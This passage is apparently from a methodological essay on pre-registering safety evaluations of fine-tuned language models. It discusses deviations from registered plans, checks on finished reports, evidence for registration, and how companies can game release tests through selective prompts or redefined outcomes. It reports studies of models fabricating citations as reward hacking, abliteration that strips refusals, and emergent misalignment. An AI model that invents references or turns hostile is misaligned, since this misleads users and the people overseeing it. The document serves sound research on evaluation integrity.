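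$$p > \frac{C_{\text{delay}}}{C_{\text{delay}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

A company needs much weaker evidence to delay a release than to announce that fine-tuning made a model less safe. If missing a real harm is 20 times as bad as delaying a release needlessly, the company should wait whenever the harm has more than about a 5% chance of being real. A 5% chance of being true is far too low to justify publishing a claim.

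The strongest objection to using broader readouts is that there is always another one to test. Suppose a team tests 40 readouts for worsening at the 5% level, and only one has actually worsened. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among the other 39 is 86%. If every alarm blocked a release, few models would be released, and companies would learn to measure less. A rival or hostile critic could also search any model's readouts until one looked bad.

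But the team can respond to an alarm with another test instead of a ban. With an 80% chance of detecting the one real harm, it can expect 0.8 real alarms and about 2 false ones, so only 29% of its alarms are real. Suppose it then registers a fresh test for each alarm, with new prompts, new runs and the same error rates. About 0.64 real alarms and 0.1 false ones would recur, so 87% of the remaining alarms would be real. Retesting removes most flukes but not mistakes that the judge makes every time, so people still need to read some of the answers.

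Some results warrant action even when they aren't statistically significant. Three detailed answers about making a nerve agent, out of 1,500, would change the rate of harmful compliance too little to be significant on any test. The company should still hold the model back while someone with the right expertise reads them.

The primary outcome should therefore decide what the team claims, though a bad result on a broader readout can be enough to delay or restrict a release. If harmful compliance worsened by more than the margin, reassuring secondary results shouldn't get the model released, because a team can nearly always find some.

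The company with the fiction result keeps its published claim that it found no important change in harmful compliance and an exploratory rise in compliance with disguised requests. Before releasing the model, it registers a second study with compliance with disguised requests as the primary outcome, a margin, new prompts and new training runs. If customers can't wait, it could release the model with a filter that blocks role-play and storytelling, which a support assistant hardly needs.

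## Departures from the plan and how to check a finished report

A team writes its plan before it knows how the runs will go, so few studies follow their plans exactly. Even Nikkumbh and colleagues, who kept detailed records, listed fourteen deviations. Most deviations are harmless and some improve the study, but a reader needs to find the few that could have changed the conclusion.

### Good reasons to change a plan

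Sometimes a judge makes too many mistakes to keep using it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared the versions of language models that other developers had released at each stage of post-training, to test whether post-training makes models invent references. The plan was to trust a lookup tool whenever it confirmed that a reference existed, but a blind hand check found that 8 of 20 confirmed references were fabricated. Naboulsi therefore had a second judge, a language model with web search, recheck the 6,852 confirmed references that could affect the results. It labelled 27% of them fabricated.

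A measure can also turn out nearly the same for every model. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open chat models with versions altered, without fine-tuning, so that they rarely refuse requests. The models predicted whether Polish shares would rise or fall and rated their confidence in each prediction from 0 to 1. Fafuła had registered the hypothesis that the original models would report a confidence of 0.45 or less more often than the altered ones. But no version did so in more than 0.2% of its predictions, which left almost nothing to compare.

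A provider may also withdraw a model partway through a study. Naboulsi's policy was to test both the old version and its replacement and report them in separate rows, so that one version's results were not presented as the other's.

These are all good reasons, but a team that simply dislikes its result can give them too. Any team that changes its plan should therefore report both the registered and the revised result, along with the date of each change, the reason for it, and the results the team had seen before making it.

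Fafuła did most of this for the stuck threshold. After seeing the data, Fafuła raised it to 0.60. At that threshold, the share of low-confidence predictions from Gemma rose from 16% in the original model to 30% in the altered one, the opposite of what Fafuła had predicted. The paper reports the results for both thresholds and calls the second one exploratory. At the registered threshold, Qwen's share fell by 0.15 percentage points, in the predicted direction and with an interval that excluded zero. A less scrupulous author could have reported only that figure and called the hypothesis partly confirmed.

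Another change in the same study is harder to assess. A faulty chat template had garbled the altered Gemma model's instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it. That was the right decision, but the paper gives no figures from the discarded run, so readers can't see how much the results changed.

### A new analysis or a new quantity

Some changes affect only how a team analyses its data. Naboulsi had planned to compute intervals from 10,000 simulated repeats of the analysis, found that this would take about 19,200 worker-hours of computing, and used a standard formula instead. The intervals may differ slightly, but they still describe the quantity Naboulsi had registered.

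Other changes to the plan replace the quantity being measured. Medical researchers use the term "estimand" for the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. Hopewell and colleagues list five parts: the population, the treatments compared, the endpoint, the way of summarising it, and the handling of events such as a patient stopping treatment. In a safety evaluation, these correspond roughly to the prompts, the two models, the label each answer gets, the pooling method, and the treatment of empty or cut-off answers. Changing any of them changes the question the study answers, even if the change looks like a technical detail.

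Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification*, departed from their plan in several ways at once. They asked whether a question that includes a cultural stereotype about someone draws out more of that person's private data than a neutral question does. They studied a system in which a language model answers from documents it has looked up, and did no fine-tuning.

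| | Registered | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks for a summary | Asks directly for the private detail |
| Filter | Llama Guard 3 | A program that matches patterns such as phone numbers |
| What counts as a leak | Private data that gets past the filter | Private data in the model's answer before filtering |

The registered measure shows how much private data would reach an attacker, while the one they used shows how much the model writes before any filter blocks it. They had a good reason to change the request, because the model leaked data 96 to 100% of the time when asked for a summary, and a stereotype could hardly have raised that rate. Their reason for replacing the filter is weaker. They say that Llama Guard 3 "was not run" and that pattern matching is the usual baseline, but they don't explain why it wasn't run.

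Li and colleagues list their confirmatory results as "none" and put "exploratory" in the title. They also report the checks that weakened a result they could have promoted. In questions about people with Latin American names, stereotypes reduced leaks by 10 points (p = 0.006), the opposite of their prediction. But 17 of the 20 answers counted as leaking names in the stereotype questions had only repeated a name already in the question. Without names, the difference was 8.75 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. When they replaced the neutral questions with new ones, the difference disappeared.

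A rule about a handful of answers can also change the quantity. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, tested six existing models, again without fine-tuning, on medical questions written in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. Each answer got a score from 0 to 4 for omission harm, meaning harm from leaving out information the person needed. The registration excluded empty answers, but Gringras gave them the worst score, 4. This mattered for GPT-5.2, which had 18 empty answers among its 125 scores, 17 of them to doctors:

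| Result for GPT-5.2 | As registered | As scored |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's omission score minus doctor's | +0.41 | −0.52 |
| Test of whether median omission harm exceeds 0.5 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.00003 |

With empty answers excluded, GPT-5.2 left out more for patients than for doctors, as the other five models did. With them included, it left out more for doctors. (The registered version of the significance test also averages the answers to each question first, so the second row reflects two changes.)

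Either treatment of empty answers is defensible. A doctor who receives an empty answer gets no help, which is a reason to score it 4. But in the main run, 85 of GPT-5.2's 86 empty answers had used all 2,048 tokens the study allowed, so a higher limit might have produced real answers. Gringras discloses both sets of results. However, the summary table marks the hypothesis that all six models cause omission harm as "supported", and readers have to check the note below it to learn that only five pass the registered test.

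### What the team knew at the time

The date of a change matters because it shows which results the team could already have seen. Fafuła had also predicted that the original models would use more words of doubt, and the registration required a list of those words before the run. Fafuła wrote the list only afterwards, and so reported the prediction as exploratory. The result depended on which words the list included. The altered Gemma model used 0.95 fewer words of uncertainty per 100 words than the original, but when concessions such as "although" were added to the count, it used 0.43 more of the listed words. Someone who had seen both figures could have picked a list to confirm or refute the prediction.

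Naboulsi makes this kind of problem easy to find by listing all fourteen amendments with their dates and the evidence available at the time. These four show the range:

| Date in 2026 | Amendment | What Naboulsi already knew |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Add a rule for a result the plan had not covered | A pilot on a different model had pointed to that result |
| 11 August | Recheck references that the lookup tool had confirmed | The hand check had found 8 of 20 wrong, but the main analysis had not begun |
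| 6 September | Disclose that the study had tested only 12 of 23 registered models, and add three | One of the main predictions had failed |
| 1 October | Replace the planned method for intervals | The results for 12 models, but not for 15 |

The June amendment shows that an early date isn't enough. One of Naboulsi's claims was that post-trained models invent references because users ask for references, and not just because they write longer answers. To test this, Naboulsi compared a prompt that asked for at least two citations with one that asked for a long answer and didn't mention sources. The registration explained how to read a rise of at least 5 points in invented references and how to read a smaller difference, but had no rule for a fall of 5 points or more. Then the pilot suggested that a fall was likely. Naboulsi's first draft of a rule looked like this:

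| Asking for citations, compared with asking for length | First draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 points more invention | Supports the claim | Supports the claim |
| Less than 5 points either way | Leaves the claim open until there are more data | Does not support the claim |
| At least 5 points less invention | Evidence of a broader form of the same problem | Counts against the claim |

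Under the first draft, no result could have counted against the claim. Naboulsi learned this from two critical reviews of the draft and rewrote the rule before seeing any results for the comparison. The amendment also specified the formula, because the same pilot data gave a fall of either 2 or 7 points depending on the calculation. Asking for citations produced 28 points more invention with the rechecked references and 13 points more without the recheck, so Naboulsi never had to use the new rule.

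The September amendment is the most delicate. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase invention most for questions about real but obscure works, but the analysis of twelve models didn't support this. Only after seeing this result, Naboulsi compared the registered list of models with the ones tested and found that eleven were missing and that nobody had recorded the cut. The cut lowered the study's chance of detecting the predicted effect from 97.5% to 73%.

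Adding models after a prediction fails, like adding readers in the Korean study, creates another chance of a false alarm. Naboulsi limited this risk by committing in writing, before generating any new answers, to add exactly three of the registered models, enough to raise the chance of detection above 80%, and to report both analyses whatever the results. The prediction failed again, so the second analysis produced no false alarm. If it had succeeded, readers would have had some reason to discount the result, because a researcher whose prediction held the first time might never have looked for missing models.

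### Failed predictions and untested ones

Two tests did not support Naboulsi's prediction about obscure works. The first was weak evidence against it, since the study had about a 75% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. The second was stronger evidence, because it had an 83% chance of detecting such an effect and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

Naboulsi had also made a prediction about closed commercial models but tested none of them, and calls that prediction "untested rather than unsupported". Another prediction was that the internal activations of a 70-billion-parameter model would reveal which references it had invented. Naboulsi had no money left to run that model and used an eight-billion-parameter one instead. The smaller model passed the registered threshold, but Naboulsi still lists the prediction about the larger one as untested. That takes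 some discipline, because it would be easy to present the smaller model's result as confirming the original prediction.

Fafuła tested the registered threshold, but neither version of Gemma ever reported a confidence as low as 0.45, so the result is almost no evidence for or against the idea behind the prediction. Fafuła accurately calls the prediction "not confirmed", but a reader could mistake this for evidence that the altered model was at least as doubtful as the original.

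If a team planned to test Spanish prompts but never did, it should write "we did not test Spanish prompts" in its safety report, not "we found no evidence of a rise on Spanish prompts".

### What CONSORT 2025 asks for

In their guidance on CONSORT 2025, Hopewell and colleagues accept that researchers may have legitimate reasons to change a trial's plan after it starts, such as new evidence or an unexpected problem. They ask that every version of the protocol and statistical analysis plan record what changed, why, and when. Authors should report and explain any change made after the trial began to its objectives, which include its outcomes. A separate checklist item covers changes made after the start, as well as unplanned outcomes and analyses.

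The guidance also makes such changes easier to find. Under it, a report should include the registry's name, the trial's number and the registration date. The report should provide access to the full protocol, because a registry entry often leaves important points ambiguous. The abstract should identify the primary outcome and give its result with a measure of precision.

Evaluators of language models should follow all of this and also state which results they had seen before each change. In a blinded trial, the date of a change can show this, because the researchers don't learn which patients got which treatment until the end. A team testing a language model can see results within minutes of the first run, so it could have made a change dated the same day before or after seeing them.

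### Checking a finished report

A reader or reviewer can check most of this with the registration open beside the report.

1. Find the registration and its date, and compare the date with those of the first training run and the first test. Get the full plan and every later version. Li and colleagues kept their plan in a project repository and intend to publish it after anonymous review, so until then readers have to trust their account of it.
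2. Compare the primary outcome in the two documents word for word, including the checkpoint, the judge, the answers that count as unsafe, the handling of empty answers and the margin. A clause about empty answers was enough to reverse GPT-5.2's result.
3. Count the registered outcomes and tick off each one in the report. Do the same for the planned models and checks. The *IatroBench* registration required physicians to check the main scorer, which was a language model, but they checked a different one. Only seven answers had scores from both the physicians and the main scorer. The main scorer gave these an average omission score of 1.43, while the two physicians gave 0.14 and 0.00, though with a more lenient rubric.
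4. Look up every result in the abstract in the registration. The abstract should label any that aren't there as exploratory.
5. For each amendment, find out which results the team had seen, and ask what result would have made it give up its claim. If no result would have, the rule is worthless no matter when the team wrote it.

If the team has released its labels, the reader can also calculate the registered result directly. This is often the quickest way to find out whether a change mattered.

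### An invented report with three faults

Suppose a travel company registers this plan on 2 March:

> The primary outcome is the change in the share of 400 harmful requests to which the model gives full or partial help, averaged over five training runs. We will report that there was no important rise if the 95% interval lies entirely below +3 points. The secondary outcomes are over-refusal, a guard's unsafe rate, and harmful compliance in Spanish.

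It starts training on 9 March, finishes scoring on 16 March, and publishes this abstract in April:

> We fine-tuned a chat model on booking conversations and tested it under a pre-registered plan. Harmful compliance, our primary outcome, rose by 0.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to +2.6), which rules out an important rise. Abusive replies to rude customers fell from 9% to 3%.

The results section adds the guard's rate and the Spanish figures, neither of which changed much. An appendix contains one amendment, dated 20 March: "Partial help no longer counts as harmful compliance, because the judge labelled it inconsistently."

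The registration came a week before the first run, so the report passes the first step. It fails the second, because the registered outcome includes partial help and the reported one doesn't. The amendment gives a reason for this, but the company wrote it four days after it had finished scoring. Since the company released its labels, a reader can calculate both versions:

| What counts as harmful compliance | Before | After | Change in points [95% interval] |
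|---|---|---|---|
| Full help only, as reported | 12 of 400 (3.0%) | 78 of 2,000 (3.9%) | +0.9 [−0.8, +2.6] |
| Full or partial help, as registered | 24 of 400 (6.0%) | 202 of 2,000 (10.1%) | +4.1 [+1.2, +7.0] |

Under the registered definition, harmful compliance rose, and the company can't rule out an important rise.

The third step also shows that the company registered four outcomes but reported only three, leaving out over-refusal. The result may have been embarrassing, or someone may have forgotten to run the test. A reviewer should ask for the result either way.

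The remaining fault is in the abstract. It reports a fall in abusive replies, which were not a registered outcome, but doesn't label the result as exploratory. That result takes up space that could have gone to over-refusal.

The company may be right that its judge handled partial help badly. In that case, people could have read the 136 answers that the judge had labelled as partial help, along with a sample of the rest, without knowing which model had written them. The company could then have published an abstract like this one:

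> Harmful compliance, our registered primary outcome, rose by 4.1 points (95% interval +1.2 to +7.0), so we cannot rule out an important rise. Our judge labelled partial help inconsistently. When we counted only full help, a definition we chose after seeing the results, the rise was 0.9 points (−0.8 to +2.6). We had planned to measure over-refusal but did not.

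## What pre-registration contributes, and the objections to it

A reader could catch the travel company's change of outcome because the company had registered a plan. Supporters of pre-registration usually also expect researchers who have committed to a plan to pick and choose less, so that published results become more accurate overall. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and psychology, and it is weaker than the best-known figures suggest.

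### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

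Researchers who don't have to declare an outcome in advance can report whichever one worked, and one finding suggests that this happened in the earlier trials. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a heart-related outcome other than the primary one improved significantly. If researchers had been free to present those improvements as their main results, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the 57% of earlier trials that did.

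However, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether newer treatments had been tested against stronger alternatives, and found that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less for a new treatment to add, or that the NHLBI's closer involvement in later trials had made a difference. They say their data can't show that registration caused the change.

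The primary outcomes also changed. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a measure such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Treatments can usually change these measures more easily than they can prevent deaths or heart attacks. But this can't fully explain the drop in trials finding a benefit, because the drop also appears among trials that counted deaths or illness, where 7 of 14 earlier trials found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

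Studies that compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoid confounding by changes over time, and they find much smaller differences. *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence that registered trials reported fewer positive results. In *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016*, 67% of 222 trials registered in advance had positive results, compared with 73% of 848 others, a difference that chance could explain. For the acupuncture trials in *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, the corresponding figures were 53% and 56%.

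These comparisons have a different weakness because the researchers chose whether to register. Careful researchers may be more likely both to register and to run trials large enough to detect a real benefit. That would raise the share of positive results among registered trials and hide any reduction in selective reporting. Unequal publication rates can also distort the comparison. In the anaesthesiology study, 76% of the trials registered in advance later appeared in a journal, compared with 46% of the others.

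### Switching outcomes despite a registration

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) tested whether researchers keep to the outcomes they registered. It compared all 67 trial reports that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015 with the trials' protocols or registry entries. The reports presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes correctly and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new.

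All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT guideline, which requires authors to declare such changes. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all the letters they received.

These figures show that researchers often depart from a registered plan without saying so, even in journals that have promised to prevent it. They don't measure how many trials misled readers, because an undeclared change doesn't always alter a trial's conclusion. But Goldacre and colleagues could find the changes only because the plans existed. Checking one trial took them between one and seven hours, which is more than many reviewers will spend unless asked.

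### Four comparisons in psychology

A journal accepts a registered report before anyone knows the study's results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left out registered reports, to isolate the effect of registering a plan. They matched 193 registered studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics from the same years, and found almost no difference in the share of positive results. They also summarise two earlier comparisons, one by Schäfer and Schwarz and one by Toth and colleagues:

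| Comparison | Registered studies included | Results counted | Positive, registered | Positive, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | First result on the main question | 64% | 79% |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | All formally stated hypotheses | 48% | 66% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary registrations only | Registered hypotheses; in unregistered papers, nearly all results | 69% | 68% |

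This pattern may arise because a journal's promise to publish has more effect than a dated plan. The promise removes the reward for a positive result, which ordinary registration leaves in place. But the studies also counted results differently. Van den Akker and colleagues included both minor and main results from the unregistered papers, which probably lowered those papers' share of positive results and may have hidden a real difference.

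They found clearer differences in study size. Among the registered studies, 55% included a calculation of how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the unregistered ones, and the median sample was 216 participants, compared with 116. Filling in a registration form may prompt researchers to plan better, or researchers who plan better may be more likely to register.

None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to register or not. Comparing papers within one journal removes some of the differences between the groups. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, did this for a parapsychology journal that had offered an early form of registered report since the 1970s, but they call their evidence that the format reduced questionable practices "circumstantial".

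This evidence is also difficult to apply to safety after fine-tuning. The studies treat a fall in positive results as a sign of more honest reporting, because most psychologists and drug researchers hope to find an effect. A company that wants to release a model hopes to find no change in safety, while an academic may hope to find an alarming one. If registration reduced both biases, companies would report more harm and academics less, and the overall share of positive results might not change.

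### Pre-registration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers began to experiment with pre-registration through workshops at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2019 and at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in 2020 and 2021. In language technology, van Miltenburg and colleagues argued for it in 2021, when they could find only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) wrote that the 2019 and 2021 workshops did not seem to have changed researchers' practice.

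Søgaard and colleagues present their arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One argument is that, because writing a plan takes much less work than running a study, registration could encourage researchers to claim ideas early and so discourage others from testing them. Another is that researchers who have publicly predicted a result may try harder to defend it. Søgaard and colleagues give no data on how often either happens. A plan that includes a sentence for reporting each possible result should reduce the second risk, because it commits the team to a way of reporting the result and not to a prediction.

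They also point out that negative claims are harder to establish than positive ones. One experiment can show that a technique sometimes helps, but no single experiment can show that it never does. Similarly, one fine-tune can show that harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but a company that finds no change has learned only about the model, data and prompts it tested. Registration doesn't remove this imbalance, but it does force the company to write down what it tested.

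Søgaard and colleagues conclude that registration should be mandatory only for research in which a mistake would have serious consequences, such as work on legal and medical decision systems. That criterion covers a safety check that decides whether a model is released to the public, but usually not a student's exploration of why refusals weaken.

### What Vaccaro's simulation shows

Vaccaro's anchoring experiment is the most direct demonstration of how much freedom researchers have when they test language models. It combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

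$$9 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 2 = 2{,}430.$$

Each combination gave an anchoring index. An index of zero means the first number had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1.

A researcher could even make a selected result look robust. Vaccaro imagines a paper reporting that three models from different families all show human-like anchoring. This is a less demanding check than it seems, because a researcher with nine models can choose from 84 possible groups of three, even before varying anything else.

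The simulation doesn't show how often researchers choose a set-up after seeing the results. Some of the spread also reflects real differences between models and questions, which a good study would report. Evidence about researchers' habits comes from psychology. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting, and suggest running a similar survey in machine learning.

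No published study appears to compare registered with unregistered safety evaluations after fine-tuning, so the claim that registration improves them rests on analogy and on individual cases. In a good test, the organisers would give many teams the same models, prompts and judges, and randomly assign half the teams to register a plan. The organisers would have all the results, so they could count how many unfavourable ones each team left out of its report. The share of teams reporting a safety problem would be less informative, because it would not show which teams had reported fairly.

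### Putting predictions on record

Registration can also preserve what people expected before they knew a result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, who co-discovered the effect, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues had run "a little survey" without revealing their result, and that the people they asked did not expect it.

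Without such a record, it would be hard to know whether the result was surprising. After hearing that a model trained on insecure code turned hostile, many people can think of a reason for it, and some will sincerely remember expecting it. Predictions recorded beforehand show what the people who took part actually expected. Evans calls the survey little, so it is weaker evidence of what the whole field would have predicted. It doesn't show how common or severe the misalignment is, because experts can fail to predict a small effect as easily as a large one.

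Teams choose as their primary outcome the readout where they expect damage to appear. Specialists failed to foresee that training on code would affect answers to unrelated questions, so a company's safety team will sometimes choose a readout that misses the main damage. This is a good reason to take broader readouts alongside the primary one.

Collecting predictions takes little effort. Before the runs, the support company could ask ten employees to write down the change they expect in each readout, with a range they are 90% sure will contain the result. If nine of them put the change in harmful compliance between 0 and 2 points and the actual change is 7, the company has learned that its employees' intuitions about this kind of training are unreliable. It should test more widely next time, including readouts that nobody expected to change.

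### Can a team run the study first and register afterwards?

Vaccaro quotes economists who argue that when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro replies that registration is more useful when experiments are quick and cheap, because researchers can more easily search for a set-up that gives the result they want. Medical researchers already register reviews of published studies, although anyone can reanalyse those studies at almost no cost.

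That is a good answer to the claim that registration is pointless, but a team could still search in secret and then register the set-up that worked. The registered study would remove only part of the advantage. Suppose a company secretly tries ten sets of harmful prompts. Fine-tuning raises harmful compliance by 4 points on average, but the true rise varies between prompt sets with a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance adds an independent error of 2 points to each trial. The company registers the prompt set with the lowest result:

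| | Expected change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Average over all prompt sets | +4.0 points |
| Best of the ten secret trials | −1.5 points |
| Registered study with new training runs on that prompt set | +0.2 points |

The new runs correct for luck, which accounts for less than a third of the gap between −1.5 and +4. The rest remains because the company chose prompts on which its model does behave better. A judge that tends to miss the new model's harmful answers would also give it an advantage that persists in new runs.

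The objection holds because readers can't verify what a team discloses about its pilot runs, and drawing the training seeds from a public lottery doesn't affect the choice of prompts. To remove the company's advantage, someone else has to choose the prompts.

### Does registration favour significance tests and discourage discovery?

A pre-registered study does not need a p-value, although registration forms can suggest that it does because they often ask for a hypothesis and a statistical test. Researchers can just as easily register an estimate with an interval, a margin for equivalence or a measure of how well a model predicts. The support company's plan uses an interval and a margin. Vaccaro gives the same answer, which is enough to meet the objection.

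A more serious objection is that registration could discourage discovery. Researchers found emergent misalignment "by accident", as quoted in a LessWrong post on detecting the effect in a model's activations, so no plan could have named it as an outcome. Registration doesn't forbid such accidents, and these researchers later tested their finding with a set of questions fixed in advance. But if conferences treated registration as a mark of quality, supervisors might steer students towards safe, predictable hypotheses.

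The available evidence is mildly reassuring. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. But the raters judged only finished papers, so the comparison leaves out any ideas that researchers dropped because they were hard to register.

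The objection that pre-registration limits exploration is a good argument against requiring a registered plan for every study, but a poor one against registering the single test that decides a release. A safety team can protect exploration by setting aside time for it, such as two days for trying to make the fine-tuned model misbehave in any way they can think of, and by reporting the findings as exploratory.

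### Do models change faster than plans?

A company that retrains its model every month can't wait three months for a plan to be reviewed, but it can register one standing plan and add the new model's hash, the training data and a fresh set of prompts before each test. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that in their experience registering adds little work, since researchers have to make most of the decisions anyway.

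A standing plan needs a rule about failed attempts. The support company's release rule requires the whole 95% interval to lie below a rise of 3 points. A training recipe that really raises harmful compliance by 3 points would pass one such test only 2.5% of the time. If the company retrained and retested after every failure, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would pass is

$$1 - 0.975^{12} = 0.26.$$

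The company should therefore report every attempt, and find out what went wrong before it tries again.

The objection about fast change is stronger for a model on someone else's server, because the provider may change or withdraw it during the study. Researchers can save the answers and record the dates, but their conclusion then applies to a version that nobody can test again. An unregistered study has the same problem. Fast change is therefore a reason to prefer short plans and quick outside reviews, but not to choose the outcome after seeing the results.

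### Can registration make a bad measure look trustworthy?

A team can register a plan to use a guard that misreads single-letter answers, follow the plan perfectly and publish a wrong result. Readers who see the word "pre-registered" may trust that result more than they should. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge a related argument from others that registration makes research more transparent without improving the reasoning behind it. They add that much of language technology lacks a theory to explain the effects it observes, which makes it harder to know what to measure.

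This objection is right, and a more detailed plan would not answer it. In the dispute over emergent misalignment, for example, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* kept the 48 registered questions but objected to the judge's instructions. Fixing the questions in advance kept the study from choosing them after seeing the results, but it did not protect against problems with those instructions.

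Registration helps critics find a bad measure, because the plan has to define the measure exactly. If the plan is public before the runs, they can object while the team can still change it. Having humans check the judge protects against a bad measure more directly.

Even a valid measure gives results for only one of many reasonable set-ups. Bell and Kampman suggest reporting the results of all of them, an approach called multiverse analysis. A fine-tuning team could register three judges, four prompt sets and two checkpoints, and publish all 24 results. It would still need to set a rule for its main claim in advance, such as using the average or the worst of the 24, because otherwise it could choose its favourite result afterwards.

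### What has to come from outside the plan

Some of these problems need other safeguards, the first of which is to keep the test prompts away from the people who train the model. Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between models, and a test set to be used only once, at the end. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) added two registrations to this routine, one before training and one before the final test. They watched six PhD students use the procedure to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers.

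Locking a test set is more reliable than having people promise not to look at it. The students couldn't open the test data until the last stage. When the researchers asked what they would do if the final score were disappointing, three of the six described adjusting the model and using the test data again. Six students are too few to show how common this is, but these three had just spent over an hour with a procedure designed to prevent such reuse.

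An outside evaluator could check safety with new harmful prompts written after the company has submitted its final weights. The company then can't have trained on those prompts or chosen them to favor its model. Once the company sees detailed results, the prompts are no longer secret, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next version. New prompts also vary in difficulty, so the evaluator has to run the original model on the same set for comparison.

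An independent evaluator can also choose the judge and decide whether a validity check has failed, two decisions that a company eager to release its model might make in its own favour. The evaluator is less independent if the company pays it, chooses which version to submit or can block publication. The company and the evaluator should agree in writing, before the tests, that the evaluator may publish the result whatever it is.

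If a study uses a bad measure, releasing the model's answers lets readers run another judge on them, or read a sample themselves, without repeating the training. Goldacre and colleagues benefited from this kind of openness when they put all their coding online. Feedback from readers revealed two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies the team had reported, and the team acknowledged both.

Released answers can't show which prompts, checkpoints or models a team tried and left out. Vaccaro makes the same point about code, which lets others repeat the published experiment but doesn't show what the researchers tried before it. So a team needs a registered plan even if it releases everything from the final study.

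Some harmful answers are too dangerous to publish. A company could give those to a few trusted researchers and publish the labels and the harmless answers. It could also post a hash of the complete file, so that anyone who later gets access to the file can check that it hasn't changed.
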